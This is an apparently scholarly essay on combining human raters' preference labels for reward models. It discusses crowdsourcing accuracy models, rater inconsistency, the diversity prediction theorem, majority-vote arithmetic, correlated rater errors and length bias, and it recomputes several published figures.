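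Estimating raters' accuracies from labels alone requires the assumption that their responses are independent given the true answer. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls this the key assumption. If rater 1 gets a statement wrong, rater 2 must be no more likely than usual to get it wrong too. Two raters with accuracies p and q then agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Raters 1 and 2 agreed on 80 statements, and each agreed with rater 3 on 50. If raters 1 and 2 are equally accurate and do better than chance, only accuracies of about 0.89, 0.89 and 0.5 fit those figures.

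Suppose, though, that raters 1 and 2 learned their doses from the same outdated leaflet, while rater 3 is a pharmacist who gets all 100 right. The labels can be the same as before. Raters 1 and 2 are each right on only the 50 statements where they agree with the pharmacist, so their true accuracy is 50%. The method still gives 89%, 89% and 50%, which ranks the expert last. The labels can't distinguish the two situations, even with more statements of the same kind. Twenty reference answers could, because the pharmacist would get all 20 right and the others about 10 each. If all three raters had copied every answer from the leaflet, they would have agreed on everything, and the method would have estimated their accuracy at 100%.

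Researchers who evaluate medical tests know this problem well, since they often use similar models when no test is certain to be right. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common reasons why tests err together: they may measure the same substance in the blood, or they may all work less well on mild cases. Ignoring these shared errors can bias the estimates of accuracy. Some models allow for them, but the analyst needs to know which tests are connected. Raters who share a training session or a culture are like tests that measure the same substance, and questions that are hard for everyone are like mild cases.

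Much of the recent evidence about labelling comes from panels of AI models that grade answers in place of people. *CARE* (2026) lists verbosity and formality among the hidden factors that can sway a whole panel of such models. Across the four tests in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Dawid–Skene ranged from 1.3 percentage points less accurate than a plain majority vote (70.7% against 72.0%, on a language test) to 0.8 points more accurate. In practice the method may do little harm, but it can't be relied on to find an error that most of the panel shares. Even *AGORA* (2026), which proposes a newer method for combining AI judges, warns that a result learned from the judges alone inherits any bias they all have.

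The method doesn't suit the joke, even if the errors are independent, because it assumes each item has one true label. If 60 of 100 people call the joke offensive and 40 don't, one group has to be counted as mistaken. Someone who regularly sides with the minority gets a low accuracy score, so their answers count for less, but a developer who wants to know the split needs those answers as much as anyone's.

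### Whether raters have a preference to report

Dawid–Skene also assumes that each rater behaves the same way throughout, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) notes. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) think that many raters don't, and that some have no preference to report.

Ghafouri and colleagues draw on sixty years of research into surveys and decisions. In the 1960s Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave answers that hardly matched. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion, perhaps out of politeness. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. A constructed preference is a judgment made on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so a change of wording can change it. For example, people choose differently when the same operation is described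 as having "90% survival" rather than "10% mortality". Ghafouri and colleagues add measurement artifacts, such as a rater misreading the task, and genuine preferences, which they expect to stay stable.

They propose four consistency tests to tell these apart. A developer can repeat a question later, reword it, show the two answers in the opposite order, or check whether the rater judges different items involving the same value in a similar way. In most preference datasets, nobody is asked the same thing twice, so they applied the first two tests to two datasets that allow it. Both contain ratings on a long scale, not choices between two answers.

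The first was PRISM, in which people score replies from AI systems. Of 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges scored by the same person, 136 (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. In a much larger pool of pairs, reported in an appendix, the figure was 55%. In 44 cases the prompt, reply and AI model were identical, and the scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues read these cases and judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artifacts and one a genuine but unsettled view. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one could see as balanced or as evasive.

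The greeting scores show a problem with recruiting for diversity. If three people had given them, the panel's diversity would be 1,355.6, over four times that of the panel that answered 50, 55 and 90. The theorem has no separate term for one person's inconsistency, so that inconsistency is included in the diversity term.

The split into four types deserves less confidence than the scores. Ghafouri and colleagues classified inconsistencies partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about such content, and they classified every inconsistency about a greeting or a thank-you as a non-attitude. They take the strong link between content and type as support for their categories, but that link largely follows from how they classified the cases. They also looked only at inconsistent cases, so they can't say how common non-attitudes are overall.

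To test the effect of wording, the researchers used PluriHarms, the dataset with 100 raters per prompt. They found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged that three pairs made the same request in different words. On those three pairs, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. One rater scored a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. In each of the other four pairs, the researchers judged one prompt clearly worse, yet the rater scored it more than 15 points milder in 7.9% of 392 comparisons.

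One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and readers may disagree. The reactor request had an average rating of 79.6 in the wording that mentions ignoring alarms and 64.7 in the other. Perhaps the first request is more worrying. If it isn't, the problem for θ is worse, because wording alone moved the average of 91 people by about 15 points. A larger sample would estimate each average more precisely but wouldn't show which one is the target.

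### The 13-point shift and the flipped labels

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether raters' inconsistency changes the combined ratings. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by how much the same rater's scores varied within random sets of prompts. A ratio near 1 means the rater scores prompts on one theme no more alike than prompts picked at random. The less consistent half of the raters were also more permissive, giving harm scores 13.19 points lower on average than the other half.

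The 13.19 points are the gap between the two halves. Dropping one half moves the group's average by half the gap, or about 6.6 points, not the shift of over 13 points that the abstract attributes to filtering out inconsistent raters.

Ghafouri and colleagues' other headline finding is that filtering raters flips the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Compared with draws from all the raters, the verdict flipped for 17 of the 150 prompts when they drew only from the consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The 18.6% appears to be the sum, 28 out of 150. Removing only the inconsistent raters flips the verdict for 17 prompts, or 11.3%.

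It is still a lot for one verdict in nine to depend on which raters a developer keeps. The share would probably be lower in ordinary data, because Li and colleagues deliberately filled the dataset with borderline prompts, on which verdicts flip easily.

It is also unclear what the ratio measures. Li and colleagues selected prompts that range from harmless to plainly dangerous, so a careful rater should often give quite different scores to two prompts on the same theme. The ratio may therefore make a rater who distinguishes mild cases from severe ones look less consistent than one who scores everything about child safety near 100. This could explain at least part of the link between consistency and severity. Even if the ratio identifies unreliable raters, nobody has shown that the stricter half is closer to the truth, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better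 reward models.

Raters who passed attention checks were still inconsistent, and the inconsistencies varied with the type of content, so inattention probably doesn't fully explain them. Age, education, politics and personality barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so a recruiter can't avoid the problem by screening for these traits.

### Weak preferences

An unstable choice can still contain information. Someone who picks answer A over answer B three times out of four has a weak preference for A, and the Bradley–Terry model can represent that 75% chance as a score difference of about 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, but they object that such a model can't distinguish a weak preference from no preference at all, or from a habit such as favouring whichever answer comes first.

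*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test with real choices between two answers. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and picked the same side 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called the chosen answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". If each person has a favourite in each pair and chooses it with some fixed probability, then, ignoring ties, a repeat rate of 68% implies a probability of 80%, and the rates for the two subgroups imply about 85% and 71%. These results look like weak preferences of different strengths, and discarding them would lose information.

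The same 68% would appear if people had firm preferences in 36% of the comparisons and guessed in the other 64%, since half of the guesses would match by chance. Two answers per comparison aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. The difference matters to a developer because every label carries a little information under the earlier explanation, while most labels carry none under this one. The higher rate for "much better" is consistent with both explanations, and ten people are too few to settle much.

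Checking a rater's consistency is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, and repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 job. Repeats catch people who answer at random, but not a rater who reads "helpful" as "comforting" when the developer meant "informative", or one who puts every estimate 20 points too high, because both will give the same answer the second time.

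## Votes between two answers instead of numerical estimates

Premise 4 is that the identity fits the way developers combine preference labels. If a developer codes a vote for A as 1 and a vote for B as 0, the identity holds for any panel, but it gives much less reason to want a diverse panel.

### Ones and zeros

Let v be the share of the panel that votes for A. The panel's average is also v, because averaging ones and zeros gives the share of ones. Each A voter is 1 − v away from this average and each B voter is v away, so the prediction diversity is

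v(1 − v)² + (1 − v)v² = v(1 − v)

Diversity is 0 when the panel is unanimous and reaches its maximum, 0.25, at a tie.

The same formula converts published agreement rates into diversity. Two people picked at random from a large panel disagree with probability 2v(1 − v), which is twice the diversity. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports that its training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which it calls "quite high". Their 27.4% disagreement rate gives an average diversity of about 0.137, roughly that of an 84–16 split.

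Suppose A gives the right dose of paracetamol and B a wrong one, so that θ is 1. Every vote for A has an error of 0 and every vote for B an error of 1, which makes the average individual error 1 − v. Subtracting the diversity gives the collective error:

(1 − v) − v(1 − v) = (1 − v)²

The table applies this to five raters. In the last column, the target is instead a population share of 0.6, as when raters compare two poems and 60% of readers would prefer A.

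| Votes for A and B | Diversity | Collective error if A is right (θ = 1) | Collective error if 60% prefer A (θ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 4–1 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 3–2 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 2–3 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 1–4 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0–5 | 0 | 1 | 0.36 |

When A is the right answer, the best panel votes unanimously for A. Going from 5–0 to 3–2 raises the diversity from 0 to 0.24 and the collective error from 0 to 0.16. If the target is instead a share of 0.6, the 3–2 panel is exactly right, as it was for the offensive joke.

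Premise 2 holds when average individual error is fixed, but that condition doesn't help with votes that have a right answer, because fixing the error also fixes the diversity. If the average individual error is e, the diversity is e(1 − e) and the collective error is e², so two panels that are equally accurate on a comparison are also equally diverse. Wrong votes are all wrong in the same direction, so they can't cancel each other the way an estimate that is 10 too high cancels one that is 10 too low.

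Diversity can make more difference over several comparisons. Suppose three raters judge three comparisons and each makes one mistake. If they all make it on the same comparison, the average diversity is 0 and the average collective error is 1/3. If each makes it on a different comparison, the average diversity is 2/9 and the average collective error falls to 1/9. Having raters who err on different comparisons is therefore useful, at least for a developer who keeps the vote shares and uses squared error.

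### Majority votes

Many developers don't keep the shares. They train on the majority's choice, which is either right or wrong.

In the example where each of the three raters errs on a different comparison, every vote goes 2–1 and the majority is right all three times. If each rater is instead right only once, again on a different comparison, every vote still goes 2–1, but the majority is wrong all three times. The diversity is 2/9 for every comparison in both cases.

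The raters in the losing panel are also less accurate, which might seem to explain the result. A fourth comparison removes that difference:

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on three comparisons | 2–1 for the right answer | 2–1 for the wrong answer |
| Votes on the fourth | 3–0 for the wrong answer | 3–0 for the right answer |
| Each rater's correct votes | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Average diversity | 0.167 | 0.167 |
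| Average collective error, in squares | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Correct majorities | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

All three terms of the theorem are the same for both panels, yet one majority is right three times as often as the other.

Brown and Kuncheva (2010), in *“Good” and “Bad” Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles*, found a formula that does give the majority's error rate. They measure diversity on each comparison as the share of members who vote against the majority, and call it good where the majority is right and bad where it is wrong:

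majority's error rate = average individual error rate − good diversity + bad diversity

For panel 1 this gives 1/2 − 1/4 + 0 = 1/4, and for panel 2 it gives 1/2 − 0 + 1/4 = 3/4. Brown and Kuncheva attribute the difference to wasted votes. A correct vote is wasted if it is the third in a 3–0 vote for the right answer or the only one in a 2–1 vote for the wrong answer. Three raters who are each right 60% of the time can therefore have a majority that is wrong from 10% to 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 35% of the time.

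A developer can observe how often raters dissent, but can't tell good dissent from bad without knowing the right answers. The effect of dissent is also less predictable in a small panel. Brown and Kuncheva drew 50 groups of each size from a pool of 2,000 simple computer classifiers that were only slightly better than chance. Some groups of three did far better than their members and others far worse, while the groups of 1,001 all gave similar results. Brown and Kuncheva then drew groups from a pool of more accurate classifiers. Voting improved these groups less, but they still made fewer errors than the groups from the weaker pool.

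### Convexity and bracketing

Even when raters give numbers, some of the gain in the theorem comes from squaring the errors. The philosopher Aidan Lyon argues that the theorem depends on a convex measure of error, meaning that the error of the average of two estimates is never larger than the average of their errors. With other measures, the gain has to come from bracketing, where some estimates fall below the target and others above it.

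Suppose the target is 60 and two raters say 50 and 55. They miss by 7.5 on average, and their average, 52.5, also misses by 7.5, so averaging doesn't reduce the error when it is measured by distance, the borderline case of a convex measure. Averaging does reduce the squared error, from 62.5 to 56.25, because a miss of 10 counts four times as much as a miss of 5 when squared. If the measure is the square root of the distance, which isn't convex, averaging increases the error slightly, from 2.70 to 2.74. If the second rater says 75 instead of 55, so that the two answers bracket the target, averaging reduces the error on all three measures.

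Neither probabilities nor votes can bracket a true-or-false answer, meaning fall on both sides of it. If a statement is true, the target is 1, and no probability or vote exceeds 1. Two raters who give it probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 have an average absolute error of 0.25, and the average of their estimates, 0.75, has the same error. Averaging reduces only the squared error, from 0.085 to 0.0625, a gain of 0.0225. Votes of 0 and 1 do bracket the target when it is a population share, such as 0.6.

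Squared error is still a reasonable way to score probabilities. A rater who thinks a statement is 75% likely to be true gets the lowest expected squared error by saying 0.75. Under absolute error, the best report would be 1, so paying raters by that measure would encourage them to exaggerate. But lower squared error doesn't necessarily mean more correct labels. The LessWrong forum post *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* objects to reading the identity as general advice to move towards other people's opinions. It argues that if sharing views worked like averaging them, anyone scored by a concave measure, rather than a convex one such as squared error, should avoid hearing other people's opinions.

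The same condition determines whether larger groups do better. In *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, Mattei and Garreau (2023) prove that, for groups whose members are expected to be equally good, adding members never makes the average prediction worse if and only if the measure of error is convex. Counting wrong answers isn't convex. Under that measure, broadly speaking, good groups get better as they grow and bad groups get worse. If independent raters are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 64.8% of the time and a majority vote of five 68.3%. If they are each right 40% of the time, the figures are 35.2% and 31.7%.

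Mattei and Garreau saw both effects in one experiment. They averaged the predictions of a growing number of random variants of a neural network that distinguishes melanomas from harmless growths. Accuracy rose on the images that a very large group of variants would classify correctly and fell on those it would get wrong. These effects offset each other, so accuracy over all the images followed no clear trend.

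### Other measures of error

A developer might hope for an identity for votes similar to the squared-error one for estimates. In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) looked for such identities for the common measures of error. Each one they found requires a particular way of combining the members' judgments.

| Measure of error | Way of combining | Gain over the average member |
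|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Plain average | Never negative; computable without the right answer |
| Cross-entropy | Average of the log-odds | Never negative; computable without the right answer |
| Cross-entropy | Plain average of the probabilities | Never negative; depends on the right answer |
| Right or wrong (0–1 loss) | Majority vote | Can be negative; depends on the right answer |

Cross-entropy, the penalty developers use to train reward models, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that someone gave to the right answer. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Averaging several people's log-odds and converting the result back to a probability gives what Wood and colleagues call a normalised geometric mean.

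If two raters put the chance that A is right at 0.7 and 0.97, averaging their log-odds gives a combined probability of 0.897. Its penalty is 0.085 lower than the raters' average penalty whether A or B is right, so a developer can calculate the gain before knowing which answer is right. A plain average of the two probabilities gives 0.835. Its penalty is lower than the raters' average penalty by only 0.013 if A is right, but by 0.553 if B is right, because the plain average is less confident in A.

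Diversity therefore plays much the same role in the cross-entropy identity as in the squared-error one, but the cross-entropy identity doesn't apply to clicks. If a developer counts a click on A as a probability of 1, a single wrong click has an infinite penalty. Raters would have to state probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 instead.

Under 0–1 loss, which counts only whether an answer is right or wrong, the same votes can make the majority better or worse than the average rater, depending on which answer is right. If three raters vote 2–1 for A and A is right, the majority's loss is 0 and the average rater's is 1/3, so voting reduces loss by 1/3. If B is right, the majority's loss is 1 and the average rater's is 2/3, so voting increases loss by 1/3. Wood and colleagues prove that no other way of combining votes would remove this dependence on the right answer.

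They conclude that people who build groups of models should not be "maximising diversity", because diversity trades off against the quality of the members. In one of their experiments, a group of small neural networks that read handwritten digits was much more diverse than a group of larger ones, but the larger networks performed better both individually and as a group.

### One label per comparison

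The discussion so far assumes that several raters judge the same pair, but often only one does. In an early RLHF project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), most comparisons had only one labeller each. About 10–20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers check agreement. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) write that projects usually have at most one labeller per comparison, because a second would roughly double the cost. Some projects collect three or more labels per comparison.

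With one label, the panel's average is that label and the diversity is 0, so the theorem reduces to the tautology that the rater's error equals itself.

The averaging happens later, when the developer fits the reward model. Suppose 1,000 people each judge a different pair of short poems, with one rhyming poem in each pair. If 600 people pick the rhyming poem and the model finds nothing else that predicts their choices, it learns a score difference of ln(600/400), or about 0.4, in favour of rhyme. The 1,000 people in effect form a panel on rhyme, although no two of them read the same poems. Who is on such a panel depends on how the developer assigns the work. If it hires five very different raters but gives all the poems to one of them, the model learns about the poems from that rater's choices alone.

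### What the reward model learns when raters differ

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) showed in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that this fit can recover the share of choices each answer gets in every pair. It does so exactly if one set of scores can reproduce all those shares through the Bradley–Terry formula, given enough data and a flexible enough model. Otherwise, the fit finds the closest match, with more weight on pairs that appear more often.

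Raters who differ can easily produce shares that no scores reproduce. Suppose three of five raters rank three poems A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. If all five judge every pair, the best-fitting scores give these predictions:

| Preference | Actual share of raters | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

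Most raters prefer A to each of the other poems, but the reward model gives B the highest score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Distributional Preference Learning*, which proves that when raters differ in ways the data don't record, standard preference learning follows a voting rule called the Borda count. This rule scores each answer by adding up the shares of raters who prefer it to each of the others. B gets 40% + 100% = 140%, and A gets 60% + 60% = 120%. This may be a good outcome, since nobody ranks B last. But it isn't a majority decision, and it isn't an average of numerical estimates, which the theorem requires.

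Xiao and colleagues are more optimistic about single labels. They prove that if exactly one person judges each pair, an answer that wins all its comparisons gets the highest score, and they offer this as a reason why RLHF works well in practice. But the result applies to the labels the developer happened to collect, which may not match what most people prefer. If the developer picks one of the five raters at random for each pair of poems, A wins both its comparisons only 36% of the time, while B wins both its comparisons 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the poems beat each other in a circle, so the fit gives all three the same score. Over many similar sets of poems, the proportions of single labels again approach the shares in the table, and B gets the highest score.

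Xiao and colleagues recommend that developers with several labels per pair train on the majority's choice, which here would be A. They also discuss a different aim, in which the AI system should reflect a 3–2 vote by giving the more popular answer 60% of the time and the other 40%. A developer with that aim has to keep the vote counts.

The vote shares also don't measure how strongly each rater prefers an answer. Suppose 70 of 100 raters slightly prefer A, with a personal score difference of 1, and the other 30 strongly prefer B, with a difference of 4. By the Bradley–Terry formula, each of the 70 picks A 73% of the time and each of the 30 picks A 2% of the time. About 52% of the votes go to A, so the reward model scores A slightly higher, even though the average personal score difference favours B by 0.5.

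*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies this problem for rankings of AI models. It cites a proof by Gölz and colleagues that, with one comparison per person, no number of people is enough to recover the average strength of preference. Hiring more raters gives a more precise estimate of the 52% but no information about the 0.5. Asking the same person about the same pair several times helps, because someone who picks A seven times out of ten evidently has a weaker preference than someone who picks B every time. Aiyer and Shao prove that halving the gap between the averages adds only a roughly fixed number of repeats, whereas it at least quadruples the number needed by a simpler method they analyse.

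Their result assumes that a person's repeated answers are independent, which is doubtful if the person remembers the previous answer. It also assumes that strength of preference means the same thing for everyone. LM Arena, a chatbot-comparison site they mention, had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. That is fewer than three votes per user on average, across all questions, so such data contain very few cases of one person answering the same question twice.

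*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, reports that choices between two answers can't reveal the underlying mix of preferences. A 60–40 vote may come from 60 people who always prefer A and 40 who always prefer B, or from 100 people who would each pick A 60% of the time. The survey concludes that developers need rankings of three or more answers from the same person. OpenAI had such rankings for InstructGPT but split them into pairs and fitted one set of scores for everybody.

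## Errors that raters share

A developer can work out a panel's expected error over many comparisons without knowing the target on any one of them. That expected error depends heavily on how much of each rater's error the others share.

### Bias, noise and correlation

Suppose n raters give estimates for a long series of comparisons. Write each estimate as

xᵢ = θ + b + eᵢ

The shared bias b is the same for every rater and every comparison, so if everyone estimates 10 points too high, b is 10. The rest of the error, eᵢ, changes from one comparison to the next and averages zero over the series. To simplify the algebra, we assume that every rater's eᵢ has the same variance, σ², and that every pair of raters has the same error correlation, ρ. If ρ is 0, one rater's error does not help predict another's, while if ρ is 1, all the raters make the same error on every comparison.

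The panel's average misses the target by b + ē, where ē is the average of the eᵢ. The square of this is b² + 2bē + ē². Over the series, the middle term averages zero and the last term averages the variance of ē. To get that variance, add n terms of σ² (one for each rater) to n(n − 1) terms of ρσ² (one for each rater paired with each of the others) and divide by n². The result is

expected collective error = b² + σ²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

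A single rater has an expected error of b² + σ². By the theorem, diversity is the average individual error minus the collective error, so b² drops out:

expected diversity = σ²(1 − 1/n)(1 − ρ)

Advocates of diversity know about the error formula. Page shows a version of it in his talk *Leveraging Diversity*, where he also applies the theorem to the ox.

When ρ is positive, eᵢ can be split into a shared part and a private part. The shared part, which may come from a misleading question that pushes every rater the same way, has variance ρσ². The private part is specific to each rater and has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging n raters divides the private variance by n and leaves the shared variance unchanged. Diversity depends only on the private errors, since an error that everyone makes doesn't spread the raters apart.

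Diversity can therefore rise because individual errors replace shared ones, which makes the panel more accurate, or because the raters are noisier, which doesn't. The table compares four panels of five raters.

| Panel | b | σ² | ρ | Average individual error | Diversity | Collective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 400 | 0.2 | 500 | 256 | 244 |
| Independent errors | 10 | 400 | 0 | 500 | 320 | 180 |
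| Noisier raters | 10 | 500 | 0.2 | 600 | 320 | 280 |
| Twice the bias | 20 | 400 | 0.2 | 800 | 256 | 544 |

Making the raters' errors independent raises diversity from 256 to 320, and so does making the raters noisier. Independence lowers the collective error to 180, while the added noise raises it to 280. Doubling the bias more than doubles the collective error but leaves diversity unchanged, so a developer who monitors only diversity would not notice the increase.

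### How many raters a panel is worth

Leave bias aside for a moment. A panel of m fully independent raters would have a collective error of σ²/m. Setting this equal to the variance part of the formula gives the effective number of independent raters:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between raters' errors is ρ = 0.2, five raters count as 2.8 independent raters and fifty count as 4.6. No panel can count as more than 1/ρ, which here is 5. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, describes an extreme case that Dietrich and List analysed, in which all voters rely on a few unreliable sources and even a huge electorate is no more reliable than those sources. Pivato also proves that a large electorate can find the right answer despite correlated votes, but only if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the electorate grows.

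A recruiter might respond by looking for raters whose errors are less alike. Suppose this succeeds and ρ falls from 0.2 to 0.05.

| Raters | Variance part at ρ = 0.2 | Variance part at ρ = 0.05 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.467σ² | 0.367σ² | 21% |
| 5 | 0.360σ² | 0.240σ² | 33% |
| 50 | 0.216σ² | 0.069σ² | 68% |

Making raters' errors less correlated helps least in the small panels that the argument recommends. At ρ = 0.2, private errors that haven't averaged out make up 57% of the variance part for three raters but only 7% for fifty. Shared bias shrinks the benefit further. With b = 10 and σ² = 400, lowering ρ from 0.2 to 0.05 reduces the total collective error of five raters from 244 to 196, or 20%. This benefit assumes that the recruiter can lower ρ. Keck and Tang's measured correlations, in the next section, give some guidance on whether that is possible.

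By this formula, a small panel gets most of the benefit of averaging. Averaging can remove at most (1 − ρ)σ², the private variance, and five raters remove 80% of it whatever ρ is. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) found this pattern in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which Reia and Fontanari also studied. Diebold et al. put ρ at 0.80 to 0.84 for forecasts of economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. For the shortest-range forecasts, averaging five economists cut the squared error by 16% for growth and 34% for inflation. Averaging fifteen cut it by only 18% and 39%.

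Real raters differ in accuracy, and some pairs of raters are more alike than others. Diebold and colleagues prove that the formula still holds on average for randomly drawn groups if σ² is the average variance and ρ is the average covariance divided by that variance. The formula also holds for a particular panel if it uses that panel's own averages.

Few developers could do this calculation for preference labels, at least from public data, because it requires a target and several people's separate labels on the same comparisons. *Whose Gold?* (2026) describes such datasets as scarce. PRISM, which contains the inconsistent greeting scores, gives each conversation to one person. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 contains combined scores without identifying the raters. MultiPref does have four labels on each of 10,461 comparisons, two from crowdworkers and two from experts, and the two experts disagree about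 half the time.

The nearest figures come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which uses tests of reasoning about short texts, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Each item had labels from 100 people, and ten of those labels counted as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. By the formula, that implies a ρ of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. But an answer was treated as correct if most of the 100 people gave it. An error that most people make would count as correct, so the true correlation could be a good deal higher.

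### When accuracy should come first

Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues modelled groups whose members may be biased and may make correlated errors in *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014). They call a crowd wise if its combined judgment has a lower expected squared error than that of a member picked at random, where some members may be more likely to be picked than others. They found that the crowd's advantage is largest when its members' judgments are as negatively correlated as possible. They conclude that the best person to add is the one who differs most from the rest.

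Negative correlation between raters' errors would be valuable in a diverse panel, and a small panel can have a more negative correlation than a large one. The lowest possible ρ for n raters is −1/(n − 1), which is −0.5 for three raters, −0.25 for five and −0.02 for fifty, and at that value the variance part of the panel's error vanishes. But to reach it, a recruiter would need people who reliably err in opposite directions on the same comparison. Diebold and colleagues remark that economists' errors are invariably positively correlated because economists use overlapping information.

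A crowd can also be "wise", in the sense of beating its individual members, without being accurate. If the crowd's judgment is a plain average and it is compared with a member picked with equal probability, its advantage equals its diversity. In the table of four panels, doubling the bias leaves this advantage at 256 even though the panel becomes much less accurate. Davis-Stober and colleagues re-analysed a sports betting experiment with biased participants and found that the crowd was "not particularly accurate" but still beat its individual members. More practically, they found that combining judgments is almost always better than relying on one person, unless you can be nearly certain who the best person is.

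In *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, Lamberson and Page (2012) studied which mix of forecaster types gives a group the lowest error. Forecasters of the same type are equally accurate, and their errors vary together more than those of forecasters from different types. They found that the most accurate type should be in the majority in a small group, but that a large group should be dominated by the type whose members' errors have the lowest covariance with each other.

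An example shows why the answer changes. Suppose a developer can hire specialists who trained together or generalists who learned from many sources. Each specialist's errors have a variance of 200, and any two specialists' errors have a covariance of 60. For generalists, the variance is 500 and the covariance is 20. Assume that nobody is biased and that specialists' errors are unrelated to generalists' errors.

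| Share of specialists | Collective error, five raters | Collective error, fifty raters |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88.0 | 62.8 |
| 80% | 80.8 | 43.4 |
| 60% | 80.0 | 30.3 |
| 40% | 85.6 | 23.7 |
| 20% | 97.6 | 23.4 |
| 0% | 116.0 | 29.6 |

The best panel of five has three specialists, while the best panel of fifty has only 15, with an error of 22.8. As a panel grows, averaging shrinks the contribution of each rater's own variance, but the covariances between raters remain. A developer with money for only five raters should therefore consider each rater's accuracy first. Some variety still helps, since replacing two of five specialists with generalists lowers the error from 88 to 80, but a panel of five generalists, the most varied by training, has the highest error of all.

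Accuracy still matters in large groups. In *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* (2015), Davis-Stober and colleagues extend the analysis to forecasters who may be biased. They find that in large groups diversity trades off linearly with accuracy, so offsetting a given loss of accuracy takes the same amount of extra diversity however diverse the group already is.

Majority voting provides a better argument for small panels. Suppose each rater is right 80% of the time on two thirds of the comparisons and 40% of the time on the rest, because the same comparisons mislead most people. A single rater is then right 66.7% of the time overall. The majority is right 71.5% of the time with three raters, 73.4% with five and 74.2% with nine. Beyond nine, accuracy declines toward 66.7%, because a very large panel gets almost every easy comparison right and almost every misleading one wrong.

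*Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds* reports this pattern as a general result for mixtures in which easy tasks are more common than hard ones and accuracy on them is further from chance. Kao and Couzin reach a similar conclusion about groups of animals and people in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*. But in the first paper, the smaller committee can be drawn at random from a larger pool of experts, so the result supports using a small panel but not a deliberately diverse one.

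### Length and confident tone

A preference that most people share may be an error if the developer wants the more correct answer, but not if the developer wants to predict what people like. The best-documented case is raters' tendency to choose longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence of this from several data-collection projects and reports that RLHF greatly amplifies an initially slight skew. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also finds that preferred answers are longer on average, but calls the effect modest and the link between length and preference weak.

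Expertise doesn't seem to prevent raters from sharing a bias toward length. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 practising lawyers to compare pieces of legal work that an AI model had written to three levels of quality. The lawyers picked the piece from the higher level 66.9% of the time, but the better pieces also tended to be longer. The researchers then had the weaker pieces regenerated to be longer than the better ones, and returning lawyers judged 300 of the new pairs. Yang and colleagues estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' original margin over chance is associated with length. The estimate assumes that being longer helps the better piece as much as being shorter hurts it. They also warn that a longer piece of legal work may actually be better, for instance because it covers more exceptions.

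These lawyers were a fairly mixed group, with 3 to 35 years of experience in litigation, transactions, regulation and employment law, but their preferences were still linked to answer length. A more varied panel would help only if it included enough people who prefer short answers to offset those who prefer long ones. Developers can instead correct for length in the data or the reward model, but *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a test in which two such corrections lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters had favoured the longer answer.

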